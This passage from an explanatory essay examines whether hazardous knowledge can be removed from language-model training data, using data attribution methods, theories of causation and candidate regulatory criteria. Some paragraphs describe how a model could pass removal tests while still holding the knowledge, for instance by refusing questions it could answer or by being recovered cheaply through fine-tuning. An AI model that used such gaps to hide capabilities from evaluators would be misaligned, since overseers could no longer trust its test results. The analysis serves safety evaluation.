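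*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines the data support of a prediction as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes retrained models get it wrong on average. In the 20-document example, the data support would contain sixteen documents. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) addresses a similar question, so that people can contest a decision that depends on only a few examples.

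Trying every subset is impossible, so Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the results to predict which deletions would do the most damage, then tested these predictions by retraining without groups of 10, 20, 40 or more images. About half of the 300 test images had an estimated support of 250 training images or fewer, and a fifth had fewer than 40. For over 90% of the test images, retraining confirmed that the deletion was large enough, though a smaller one might also have worked.

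Each of those classifiers took 17 seconds to train. Nobody can train a large language model that quickly, so developers will have to measure only a few points on the curve or use smaller models, which may have different thresholds.

Planting invented facts in the training data is a cheaper option. Gaber and colleagues planted 2,048, with different groups of facts appearing about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. One training run like this shows roughly how many documents a model of that size needs to learn a fact. However, nothing else in the data supports an invented fact, so the model might need fewer documents to learn a real hazardous one.

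### Estimate group effects without retraining

Influence functions use the finished model to estimate the effect of deleting training examples. They calculate how the parameters would shift if training gave an example slightly less weight, and how that shift would change the model's error on a test question. The standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' individual effects. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that these sums correlate well with the groups' actual effects, even when the estimated sizes are badly wrong. The sums may be good enough to rank groups, but not to certify that a group has little effect.

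On the smooth curve, adding up the effects of single documents can give a very wrong total. Deleting one of 20 documents lowers the chance that the model knows the fact by about 0.03 percentage points, so the sum for all 20 is about 0.7 points, but deleting all 20 lowers the chance by 99.9 points. Adding the first document when there are none raises the chance by 30 points, so the sum for 20 documents is 600 points.

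Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how the examples work together. Their estimate for deleting a group S is

(1/N) ∇f · u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

N is the number of training examples and f is the error on the test question. ∇f and H_f are the slope and curvature of that error at the trained model, and u_S is the sum of the parameter shifts linked to each example in S. If k examples all push the model in the same direction, the first term grows in proportion to k and the second in proportion to k². In six small experiments, the largest with a modest image classifier, this formula matched the results of actual retraining much better than the plain sum did.

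It still relies on the slope and curvature at the trained model, and both can be tiny when many documents teach the same thing. A similar correction on the smooth curve raises the estimate for deleting all 20 documents from 0.7 points to only about 3. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores whole groups by how much more uncertain the answer becomes without them, which favors varied groups over near-copies.

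### Share out the credit

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For training data, imagine adding the sources one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in the model's performance when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [U(sources before i, plus i) − U(sources before i)]

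U is the performance of a model trained on those sources. In the 20-document example, only the fifth document added changes U. Each document is fifth in one-twentieth of the possible orders, so each gets a credit of 0.05, and together they get the full credit of 1.

*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) recommends either this value or the related Banzhaf value, because one-at-a-time deletion gives little information when data are redundant. The Banzhaf value weights every possible subset of the other sources equally. Each of the 20 documents would get about 0.007, the same small number as with random halves.

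The Shapley value shows that the documents matter, but not how many must be removed. Each would also get 0.05 if any single document were enough, or if the model needed all 20. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) also shows that exact copies receive credit at the expense of the original contributors. If a hazardous fact had 1,000 interchangeable sources, each would get 0.001, and a developer who deleted only documents above 0.01 would delete none of them. Adding up the values for a whole topic is safer. Even 20 documents have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so in practice developers can only estimate the average from a sample, and each subset they try requires a trained model.

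### Copies, paraphrases and stray passages

These methods depend on recognizing a source. Software can easily find exact copies by matching the text. Near-copies like the ones Meeus and colleagues made require a looser comparison.

Paraphrases state the same fact in different words, as the five DUSK documents about the same professors do. A text search finds paraphrases that share distinctive terms, as Yu and colleagues' documents did, but it may miss a lecture that explains a technique without naming it.

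Short passages inside unrelated documents are harder to find. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an example from GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped build. GPT-2 was trained on English documents but, surprisingly, could produce some basic French. Some of the English pages contained a little French, such as a speaker quoting a French saying. Counting French documents would have missed these passages, and deleting every page that contained one would have removed a lot of ordinary English. To find such passages, a developer has to score individual words or sentences instead of whole documents.

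### Facts that no document states

A model can also work out a fact from scattered hints. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used harmless puzzles to test whether a model could recover censored knowledge this way.

In one experiment, researchers chose five cities, including Paris, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distances and directions between these cities and known ones. No statement named any of the five cities. The known city in each statement was at least 2,000 kilometers from the labeled one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

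Across ten trained models, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time when asked directly. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked what people eat in the hidden city, with foods from neighboring countries as the wrong options, it gave the right food an average probability of 57% without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

Another puzzle used biased coins, and each training example showed only the results of flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models' answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave were enough to identify the right bias for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The other three puzzles involved unknown functions, mixtures of two functions, and logical variables that the model had to infer from formulas.

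Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the models could do as well when the examples were in the prompt instead of the training data. GPT-3.5 did worse, even with up to 200 examples, which suggests that it had worked out the answers during training. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles where they compared the two.

The results were unreliable on harder puzzles, and each training set was built only to teach the hidden facts. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because it would need much more complex inference. Models have improved a lot since then, so that judgment may no longer hold. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions later experiments in which models, when asked, could describe a behavior researchers had trained them to show. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) looks for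 simple mechanisms behind such results.

Counting the documents that state a fact misses sources that only imply it. A search for documents that mention both City 50337 and Paris would find none, although the model had 5,045 examples about that city to learn from. No small group of those examples is essential, because many different selections of distances would point to the same place. If a developer deletes every document known to state a hazardous fact and the retrained model still knows it, the developer can't tell from that result alone whether the search missed some documents or the model inferred the fact from what was left.

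## Learn from cases where the but-for test fails

Under the but-for test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. A developer applies this test by deleting a document, retraining the model and checking whether it can still state a fact. In the 20-document example, any five documents are enough to teach the fact, so every document fails the test. Taken literally, this result means that no document helped teach the fact, even though the model learned it only from these documents.

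According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the most common explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (civil claims for harm). Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over the cases it gets wrong, and some of those cases have the same structure as training data in which many documents teach one fact.

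### Lewis's account of causation

Suppose two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either alone would have burned it down. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so neither passes the but-for test. This is overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and the effect would still have occurred if any one of them had been absent.

In preemption, only one of the candidate causes brings about the effect, and it cuts off a backup that would otherwise have done so. David Lewis's 1973 paper *Causation* offers a fix for some of these cases.

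Lewis first made the but-for idea precise. To determine what would have happened without an event c, he considered the possible worlds without c that are most like the actual world. If another event e doesn't occur in those worlds either, e depends on c. These worlds normally match the actual past until just before c, so we can't infer from c's absence that the events leading up to it were different. Lewis then defined a causal chain as a series of actual events in which each depends on the one before. An event c causes e if such a chain leads from c to e.

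The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who both aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him. B would have fired otherwise, but holds back when he sees A pull her trigger. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, since B would have killed the dictator if A hadn't. But A's bullet being in midair depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because B has given up by then. A is therefore connected to the death by a chain of two dependences, while B has no such chain.

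This is early preemption, because the backup stops before the main process has finished. Chains don't help with late preemption, where the backup is still running when the effect occurs. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Because Billy's rock was already on its way, the bottle would have broken even if Suzy's had vanished in midflight, so the chain from her throw to the breaking lacks its last link. Chains fail for the two fires for much the same reason.

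Courts seem to have fairly clear judgments about overdetermination. Lewis thought people have none, which would make such cases a poor test of a theory, so he didn't think the failure there mattered much. When two culpable people each do something sufficient for a harm, both are liable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and a person is almost always liable even if the other sufficient cause was natural, such as an avalanche. Courts also impose liability where any two of three factors would have been enough, which is the 20-document example on a smaller scale. In preemption cases, they hold liable only the person whose act actually caused the harm.

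Lewis rejected the reply to late preemption that the actual breaking did depend on Suzy, because without her the bottle would have broken a moment later and in a slightly different way. Collins retells his counterexample in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*. A man eats some pudding and then drinks a poison that kills more slowly on a full stomach. If any change in timing or manner made it a different death, the pudding would wrongly count as a cause of his death.

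The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Nearly every document in the training data changes the parameters a little, including recipes and football reports. Training without almost any one of them would therefore produce a slightly different model, but this doesn't show that the deleted document taught the fact.

In 2000, Lewis built a theory on a milder version of the idea, in which c influences e if small changes to when and how c happens would change whether, when or how e happens. If Suzy's rock had been lighter, the bottle would have broken differently, but a lighter rock from Billy would have made no difference. Critics replied that Billy could also have thrown earlier and hit the bottle first, so the theory needs a limit on how large the changes may be. Under the theory, December rain is also a cause of a February forest fire if the forest would otherwise have burned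 in January.

Lewis also loosened the theory for chancy events, so that e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. This version doesn't help when learning follows a smooth curve, because deleting one of 20 documents barely changes the chance that the model knows the fact.

### Dependence and production

*Two Concepts of Causation* (Hall, 2004) concludes that people use the word "cause" for two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test captures. The other is production, which means helping to bring about an effect through a connected process. The two usually occur together, but Suzy's throw produces the breaking even though the breaking doesn't depend on it, and each fire helps produce the burned house even though the house would have burned without that fire.

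An effect can also depend on something that doesn't produce it. Suppose someone holds back a lifeguard who would have saved a drowning swimmer. The swimmer's death depends on that act, but the water produced it. Courts often treat the person in such cases as having caused the death, but sometimes as having merely allowed it.

Dependence and production both occur in training. If a data filter crashes and lets in all 20 documents, the model's knowledge depends on the crash, even though the crash taught it nothing. Each document may have helped produce that knowledge, but removing any one of them would leave it intact. A retraining test that shows no change is therefore evidence only about dependence, not about whether a document helped produce the knowledge.

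Production is harder to test for. Hall thought a cause must produce its effect through a continuous series of events, and that whether it does so depends only on the process itself, not on any backups. Jonathan Schaffer's cases of "trumping" challenge the second idea. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance on the major's order. The sergeant's shout reaches them just as it would have if the major had stayed silent, so we can't tell from that process alone that the shout didn't cause the advance. Language models also pose a practical problem, because all the documents adjust the same parameters and leave no separate process to trace.

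### Sufficient sets in philosophy and law

J. L. Mackie started from sufficiency instead of the but-for test in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). Suppose a short circuit sets a house on fire. The short circuit wasn't sufficient alone, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But it was a necessary part of a group of conditions that were sufficient together. The group wasn't necessary, since a knocked-over lamp could also have burned the house down. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

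Collins describes two difficulties for theories of this type. They can get the direction of causation wrong, because an effect, combined with the laws of nature, is often sufficient to show that its cause occurred. They can also wrongly count a by-product as a cause. A falling barometer reliably comes before a storm, but low pressure causes both. In training data, a bibliography that always appears alongside the 20 documents could look like part of what teaches the fact. A developer can rule that out by retraining with and without the bibliography, and so doesn't have to rely on regularities alone.

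The legal version is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from 1985 onward. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held, and that were sufficient for the effect but would not have been without it.

In Wright's pollution case, seven factories each release one unit of waste into a river, and five units are enough to cause the damage. Under the but-for test, none of the factories is a cause, because six units would remain without any one of them. Under NESS, each factory is a cause, because its unit and those of any four others are enough to cause the damage, while those four units alone are not.

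The 20 documents have the same structure:

1. Take document 1 and any four others. All five were in the training data.
2. Those five are enough to teach the model the fact, whatever else the data contains.
3. Without document 1, the remaining four are not enough.
4. Document 1 is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause.

There are 3,876 ways to choose the other four, and one is enough for the argument. The same argument applies to every document, so all 20 are causes.

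But sources rarely contribute equally, and NESS gives odd results when they don't. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Julie's dose is sufficient alone, and no set is sufficient without it, so Jane's dose is never a necessary element. Jane would not count as a cause under NESS even if she had given 99% of a lethal dose. But she would count as one if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options.

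Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that kind of dependence more readily. In another of Wright's cases, one defendant discharges 15 units of waste and a second discharges 13, when 14 are enough for the injury. If the first can only switch the discharge on or off, the second is not a cause. If the first could have released any amount, the second is a cause, because had the first released four units, the second's 13 would have determined whether the injury occurred.

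Whether a document in the training data counts as a cause can depend on how finely the developer can cut that data. Suppose a textbook contains a whole hazardous procedure and a paper contains half of it. If the developer can only keep or delete the entire textbook, the paper isn't a cause. If the developer can cut individual passages, as in Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering, half of the textbook's version might remain and the paper could supply the other half. A list of causes made for deleting whole documents could therefore be too short for a developer who removes passages.

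### What counts as sufficient

Halpern objects that NESS never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David killed her, yet the poison and Pamela's drinking the tea together seem sufficient for her death, and drinking the tea without the poison would not be. Under NESS, Claire therefore seems to be a cause too.

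Wright answered that the set must also include the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, which was false. Halpern replies that the set is sufficient without this condition, since a person who has drunk the tea will end up dead whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to act. And if that condition belongs in the set, perhaps her lack of immunity and the absence of an antidote do too, and it is hard to say where the list should stop.

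Halpern had earlier tried to repair the test in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) by requiring a set to remain sufficient when any other facts that actually held are added. One such fact is that Pamela didn't die from the poison. Given that fact, the poisoned tea no longer guarantees her death, so Claire is not a cause. But this version also requires the set to be sufficient in all background circumstances. In Halpern's example, officials would call off an election in bad weather. No set of votes guarantees a victory in every kind of weather, so nobody's vote caused the winner to win, even on a sunny day. He therefore considered limiting the range of circumstances.

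By 2011, Wright had separated two kinds of sufficiency. It isn't enough that the effect follows logically from the conditions. They must complete the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the effect. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, turns this into mathematics by writing an equation for each event in terms of its immediate causes. In Pamela's case, the equations could be

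Death = Shot or PoisonWorks

PoisonWorks = Poisoned and Drank and not Shot

A set of conditions is sufficient for an event if the event's equation guarantees it whatever values the other variables take. A condition is a direct cause if such a set would not be sufficient without it, and an indirect cause if a chain of direct causes links it to the event. David's shot is sufficient by itself in the first equation, so it is a direct cause. Claire's poison could affect Death only through PoisonWorks, which was false, so no chain of direct causes links the poison to the death.

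This answers Halpern's objection if someone can supply the equations. Beckers concedes that the equations will mention only a small fraction of the relevant conditions. Halpern sees a benefit in having to write them down, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which equations describe the world better. In the 20-document example, the equation is that the model knows the fact if it trained on at least five of the documents. A real developer doesn't know that number and would need group deletions to find it, so NESS doesn't remove the need for them.

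Beckers also found that NESS, even with this repair, can count too many things as causes. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing let Billy's rock hit the bottle, and the hit broke it, so by the chain rule her not throwing was a cause of the breaking, even though the bottle would also have broken if she had thrown.

Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition also requires a cause to make some difference, in the sense that an alternative to it would not have caused the same effect along the same route or part of it. Suzy's restraint works through two steps, whether her rock hits and then whether Billy's does. Throwing would have worked through the first step, so her restraint no longer counts as a cause. Now suppose a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot counts as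 a cause because holding back would have led to the death by a different route, through the supervisor. All 20 documents still count too, because leaving one out could never help the model learn the fact.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use the same sort of equations but still base their definition of a cause on the but-for test. They ask whether the effect would depend on the candidate cause if circumstances were somewhat different. Successive versions of their definition differ in which changes of circumstance they allow.

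Under the original definition, from 2001, a candidate X is a cause if it meets four conditions:

- X and the effect both happened.
- In some setting of the other variables, changing X would remove the effect.
- In that same setting, with X unchanged, the effect still occurs, even if any of the variables between X and the effect take the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of X meets the other conditions.

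If the second of the two fires had never started, whether the house burned would have depended on the first, so the first is a cause. The second is also a cause by the same argument. The third condition rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on his throw. But his rock never actually hit the bottle, and when that fact is restored, his throw doesn't break it.

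Allowing the test to imagine other circumstances turned out to count too many things as causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes several examples. In one, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The original definition makes A a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on A if B had fired and C hadn't. A 2005 update fixed this by requiring the effect to still occur when only some of the imagined changes apply. But under both versions, if a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, adding a third candidate who gets no votes can make the two people who voted for the loser causes of the winner's victory.

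Halpern's modified definition is much stricter, because it allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. X is a cause if changing it would remove the effect while some set of other variables is held fixed in this way, and if no smaller part of X would do. Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle would survive if she hadn't thrown and Billy's rock still didn't hit. In the case of the two fires, the second fire can't be removed while testing the first, so the house would still burn. It would survive only if both fires were removed, so the pair is the cause and each fire is only part of it. If the house would have burned only with both fires, each would be a cause on its own. The modified definition therefore distinguishes cases where either fire is enough from cases where both are needed, while the original definition gives the same answer for both.

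Applied to the 20 documents, the two versions give different answers.

Under the original definition, we can test document 1 by supposing that 15 of the other documents are missing, which leaves four others. The model then learns the fact only if document 1 is present, because it needs five documents. Restoring any of the missing documents can't stop the model from learning, so document 1 is a cause, and so is each of the others.

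Under the modified definition, every document outside the candidate group must stay in the training data. Deleting 15 documents leaves five, which still teach the fact, but deleting 16 leaves four, which do not. Every group of 16 is therefore a cause, since no smaller group works and any larger one includes unnecessary documents. There are 4,845 such groups. No single document is a cause, but each is part of 3,876 causes. This number matches the earlier count of sufficient sets because, whenever document 1 is in a deleted group of 16, the four remaining documents would teach the fact if document 1 were added back.

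### Measure a document's responsibility

All these definitions give yes-or-no answers, so a document that almost mattered looks the same as one of thousands of duplicates. Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a graded measure, which Halpern explains with elections. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on that cause. In an 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch before a sixth could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

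A document in the 20-document example becomes decisive when exactly four of the other 19 are present. That means removing the other 15, so N is 15 and the document's degree of responsibility is 1/16.

This number carries information that the Shapley value lacks:

| Documents needed to teach the fact | Smallest deletion that removes it | Shapley value of each document | Responsibility of each document |
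| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1/20 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 1/16 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

When all the documents are interchangeable, the responsibility of each is one divided by the number of documents in the smallest deletion that removes the knowledge. If the model needs any five of the 20 documents to learn it, that deletion contains 16 documents, so each document's responsibility is 1/16. The 20 responsibilities then add up to 1.25, so they can't be read as shares of the credit.

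Halpern calls the formula naive and suggests alternatives, such as halving the responsibility with each further change needed, which would give a document here a responsibility of 1/32,768. He also considers giving some variables more weight, or counting the different ways that changes could make a cause decisive. Experiments suggest that people consider both the number of changes needed and the number of ways when they assign responsibility.

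Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for the average responsibility over all the situations a person considers possible. This average would be a risky summary for a developer who is unsure how many documents the model needs. If one, five and all 20 seem equally likely, the average is about 0.37, which makes each document look fairly important. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the model needs all 20, so a developer who relied on the average might delete too few.

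Exact calculation is also impractical for most real problems. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) point out that it involves searching through exponentially many combinations. They instead sample combinations and average the results into a graded score. Sampling can miss rare but important combinations. Their method lets an analyst concentrate on combinations of a chosen size, which would help with the 20 documents. However, it needs a causal model that can simulate what would happen under each combination.

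### Does training order create backups?

So far the 20 documents have had no order, which makes them resemble the two fires. This is probably accurate for copies in the same training batch. Training software usually adjusts the model's parameters once per batch of text, so it processes all of these copies with the same parameters, and none comes before the others.

Documents in different batches may be more like Suzy's and Billy's rocks. The usual training signal for a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word, so the signal is 90 times weaker when p is 0.99 than when p is 0.1. Suppose the first five documents have taught the model to predict the fact with confidence. The sixth is then a preempted backup. The model learns little from it, but if one of the first five had been missing, the model would have been less confident when it reached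 the sixth and would have learned more from it, making up for the missing document.

This is an inference from the formula, and it could fail in practice for two reasons. The signal shrinks only where the model already predicts the text, so a document that words the fact differently or adds a step can still teach the model something. The model may also lose some of the fact while training on other material, and later documents would then help restore it.

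Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both the inference and the second complication in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and saved copies from many stages of training. They compared passages that a model had memorized word for word after more than five appearances in the data with passages it had memorized after five or fewer. At each stage, they added the passages to a batch and calculated how training on them would change the model. On average, the often-repeated passages produced the smallest changes, as expected if later copies were mostly backups.

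But the rest of the training data kept pushing the model away from the often-repeated passages, from early in training until the end. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model needs repeated copies to keep such a passage from being overwritten. These passages were also the most sensitive to changes in the parameters, so even a small update could affect them. On average, the rest of the data pushed only weakly against passages memorized after few appearances, and those passages didn't need continued repetition. The main analysis covered 32 passages in each group and a model with a billion parameters. It tested memorization of exact wording, so facts stated in many different ways could behave differently.

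Later exposures matter while a model is still learning. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to find the right web page for a search query. A model with 600 million parameters that saw each pair of query and page 16 times ranked the right page first for 67.4% of those pairs, compared with 64.3% for a model with 14 billion parameters that saw each pair twice. Training on more varied queries for a page improved results on queries the models hadn't seen, but repeating the same queries did not. This suggests that exact copies stop contributing sooner than paraphrases do, although the experiment wasn't designed to test the order of training.

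*Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model trained on six datasets in sequence and then on one of them again. Its activations reflected the training order, and seemed to track the most recent exposure to a dataset rather than the first. Later exposure therefore changes the model's activations even when the material is familiar, though this change needn't strengthen the knowledge.

Pure preemption therefore looks unlikely. The early documents probably teach the model the fact, and the later ones reinforce it as the model gradually forgets. To find out how fast the model forgets, a developer could keep the first five documents where they are, delete the later fifteen, and test whether the model still knows the fact when training ends.

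### What caused the knowledge and what would prevent it

Suppose preemption did hold exactly, and only the first five documents taught the model anything. Training software usually shuffles the data, so each document would be among the first five in a quarter of runs, and which documents counted as causes would depend on the random seed.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition would also give a different result if the equations recorded which documents had taught the model something. If we hold fixed the fact that the last fifteen taught it nothing, deleting any one of the first five leaves only four that did, so each of the five is a cause on its own. Groups of sixteen are no longer causes, because each includes at least one of the first five, and a cause can't contain a smaller cause.

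This account describes how the model learned the fact better than one that treats all 20 documents alike, but it is a much worse guide to deletion. If a developer traced the five real causes, deleted them all and retrained the model, the next five documents would teach the fact instead. The analysis holds fixed that the later documents taught nothing, but retraining without the first five would change that.

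Courts have good reason to ignore a backup cause that did no harm, since they are deciding who is responsible for past harm. A developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge out of the next model has to delete the backup sources too.

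## Choose a criterion that redundancy cannot satisfy by default

Suppose a regulator has to write a rule for when a developer may call hazardous knowledge removed. In the 20-document example, where any five documents can teach the fact, the rule should at least fail a model that still knows it. Six criteria are worth comparing, four based on the model's training data and two on what the model can do.

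### Criteria about the training data

The retrain standard requires

U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D ∖ S)

where ≈ means that the two distributions of models are close, for example in the ε and δ sense. To check it, someone needs the forget set S, the full data D and usually some retrained models. If S contains anything from one to fifteen of the 20 documents, the retrained model knows the fact and the unlearned model may know it too. A developer can therefore pass by naming too few documents.

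Whole-concept removal replaces S in the target with S_full, every example of the concept:

U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D ∖ S_full)

Here S_full contains all 20 documents. If learning has a sharp threshold, deleting only 16 would also produce a model that hasn't learned the fact. Triantafillou and colleagues mention that removing part of a concept's data could destroy the whole concept, but they say this won't happen in practice. The smooth learning curve supports their claim, since a model trained on the remaining four documents still has a 76% chance of learning the fact.

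The weak point of this criterion is the word "concept". If the developer applies it only to documents that state the fact, documents that imply it stay in the data, like the distances that let GPT-3.5 identify City 50337 as Paris. The model can then match its target exactly and still produce the fact.

A developer could instead try to break every sufficient set. The set of deleted documents, R, must then satisfy

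R ∩ K ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set K

which means that R includes at least one document from each. In the example this takes 16 deletions, and the other four documents can stay. The developer has to know all the sources and also which combinations of them are enough. For interchangeable documents that is a single number, but real sources differ, and finding the smallest adequate deletion can then take an impractical amount of computation.

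With gradual learning, "enough" also needs a cutoff. If a set counts as sufficient when it gives the model at least an 80% chance of knowing the fact, then on the same smooth curve, deleting 16 documents would pass, leaving a 76% chance. A cutoff of 50% would require 19 deletions and leave a 30% chance. Only a cutoff of 30% or lower would require deleting all 20. The smallest passing deletion also has no margin for error. If the developer's search missed a 21st document, deleting 16 of the known 20 would leave five, which are enough to teach the fact.

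Finally, a developer could delete every source whose degree of responsibility reaches some threshold t:

1 / (Nᵢ + 1) ≥ t

Nᵢ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the model's knowledge depends on source i. Each of the 20 documents has a responsibility of 1/16, or 0.0625, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves all of them in the data and a threshold of 0.05 removes them all.

Adding sources makes this rule easier to pass. With a threshold of 0.06, the developer has to delete all 20 documents. If someone adds a 21st, the smallest deletion that removes the fact rises to 17 documents. Each document's responsibility then falls to about 0.059, which is below the threshold, so the developer can keep all 21.

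Uncertainty can have the same effect. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 0.1, because blame averages responsibility over the possibilities. If one document out of ten taught a model a fact and the developer can't tell which, each document also has a degree of blame of 0.1. A rule to delete only documents with a degree of blame of at least 0.2 would miss the document that taught the fact.

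### Criteria about the model

An ignorance level requires the model to score no better than one that never learned the subject, even under strong testing. One way to write it is

score(a(M)) ≤ score(a(M₀)) + τ, for every attack a on an agreed list

M is the model under test, M₀ is a model that never learned the subject, and τ (tau) is a small allowance for chance variation. An attack is anything a tester does to bring out knowledge, including asking a question directly, rephrasing it, or training the model further.

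Testers should apply the same attacks to M₀ because further training can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knew. Suppose a developer deletes 16 of the 20 documents and retrains. The new model passes if testers only ask about the fact. But if they train it on one more document, it has now learned from five and knows the fact, while M₀ has learned from only one and doesn't. The model therefore fails, and would have passed with 17 deletions. If the testers may add up to four documents, only deleting all 20 is enough. If they add five, M₀ learns the fact too and the comparison no longer says anything. (This assumes that a document counts equally whenever the model trains on it.)

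A developer can pass this criterion through weak testing, for instance if the model refuses questions it could answer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, describes stronger tests that use a version of the model that almost never refuses, the best available supporting software, and further training if OpenAI plans to release the parameters. A model that produces only nonsense would also pass, so the criterion needs a separate requirement for what the model should still be able to do.

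A minimum recovery cost requires

C(M) ≥ c

where C(M) is the cost of the cheapest attack that brings the model back to its former level, and c is the minimum that the standard sets. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured this cost for models that learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text. They had filtered out viral proteins, and they counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size on a given measure. They converted the computing needed into money at $4 per hour for an H100, a widely used AI chip, and even the most expensive recovery cost less than $80.

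In the 20-document example, we can count the documents needed to restore the fact. It takes one after 16 deletions and five after 20. No deletion can raise that number above five, because a model that has never seen the fact needs only five to learn it. If a regulator sets c higher than what a model needs to learn the subject for the first time, no removal can meet the standard.

The rule also has to specify which attacks count. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. If this counts as recovery, then recovery takes almost no effort with almost any capable model. If it doesn't count, a model can pass even though anyone with the right passage can get around the removal.

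| Criterion | Needed to check it | Deletions in the 20-document example | How a dangerous model could pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain standard | Forget set, full training data, retrained models | As few as one | The retain set teaches the same fact |
| Whole-concept removal | Every example of the concept, models retrained without them | 20 | Documents that only imply the fact remain |
| Breaking every sufficient set | All sources, and which combinations are enough | 16 | The search missed a source, or the cutoff is too high |
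| Responsibility threshold | Each source's responsibility | None at 0.1; 20 at 0.05 | Many sources each have a small responsibility |
| Ignorance level | The model, tests, scores of an ignorant model | 16 if testers only ask; 20 if they can add four documents | The tests are too weak |
| Minimum recovery cost | The model, attacks, the former score | 16 for a cost of one document; 20 for five | Nobody tried the cheapest attack |

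### Who can check the result

Suppose two developers each give a regulator a model that doesn't know the fact. One deleted 16 of the 20 documents before retraining, and the other deleted all 20. Only the second meets whole-concept removal, but the regulator can't tell which is which by asking the models questions or inspecting their parameters. All four criteria about training data have this problem, so a regulator without the data has to trust the developer's account of what was in it.

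Developers who build on somebody else's model are in the same position. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that their definition could allow forget sets that weren't in the training data, which would let a developer supply outside examples of the topic. But the target would still be a model retrained on D without S_full, and the developer doesn't have D. Triantafillou and colleagues also describe a proposal, distributional unlearning, that replaces the retrained model with a new data distribution that must be far from the unwanted material and close to the material worth keeping, but a developer would still need the data to check this.

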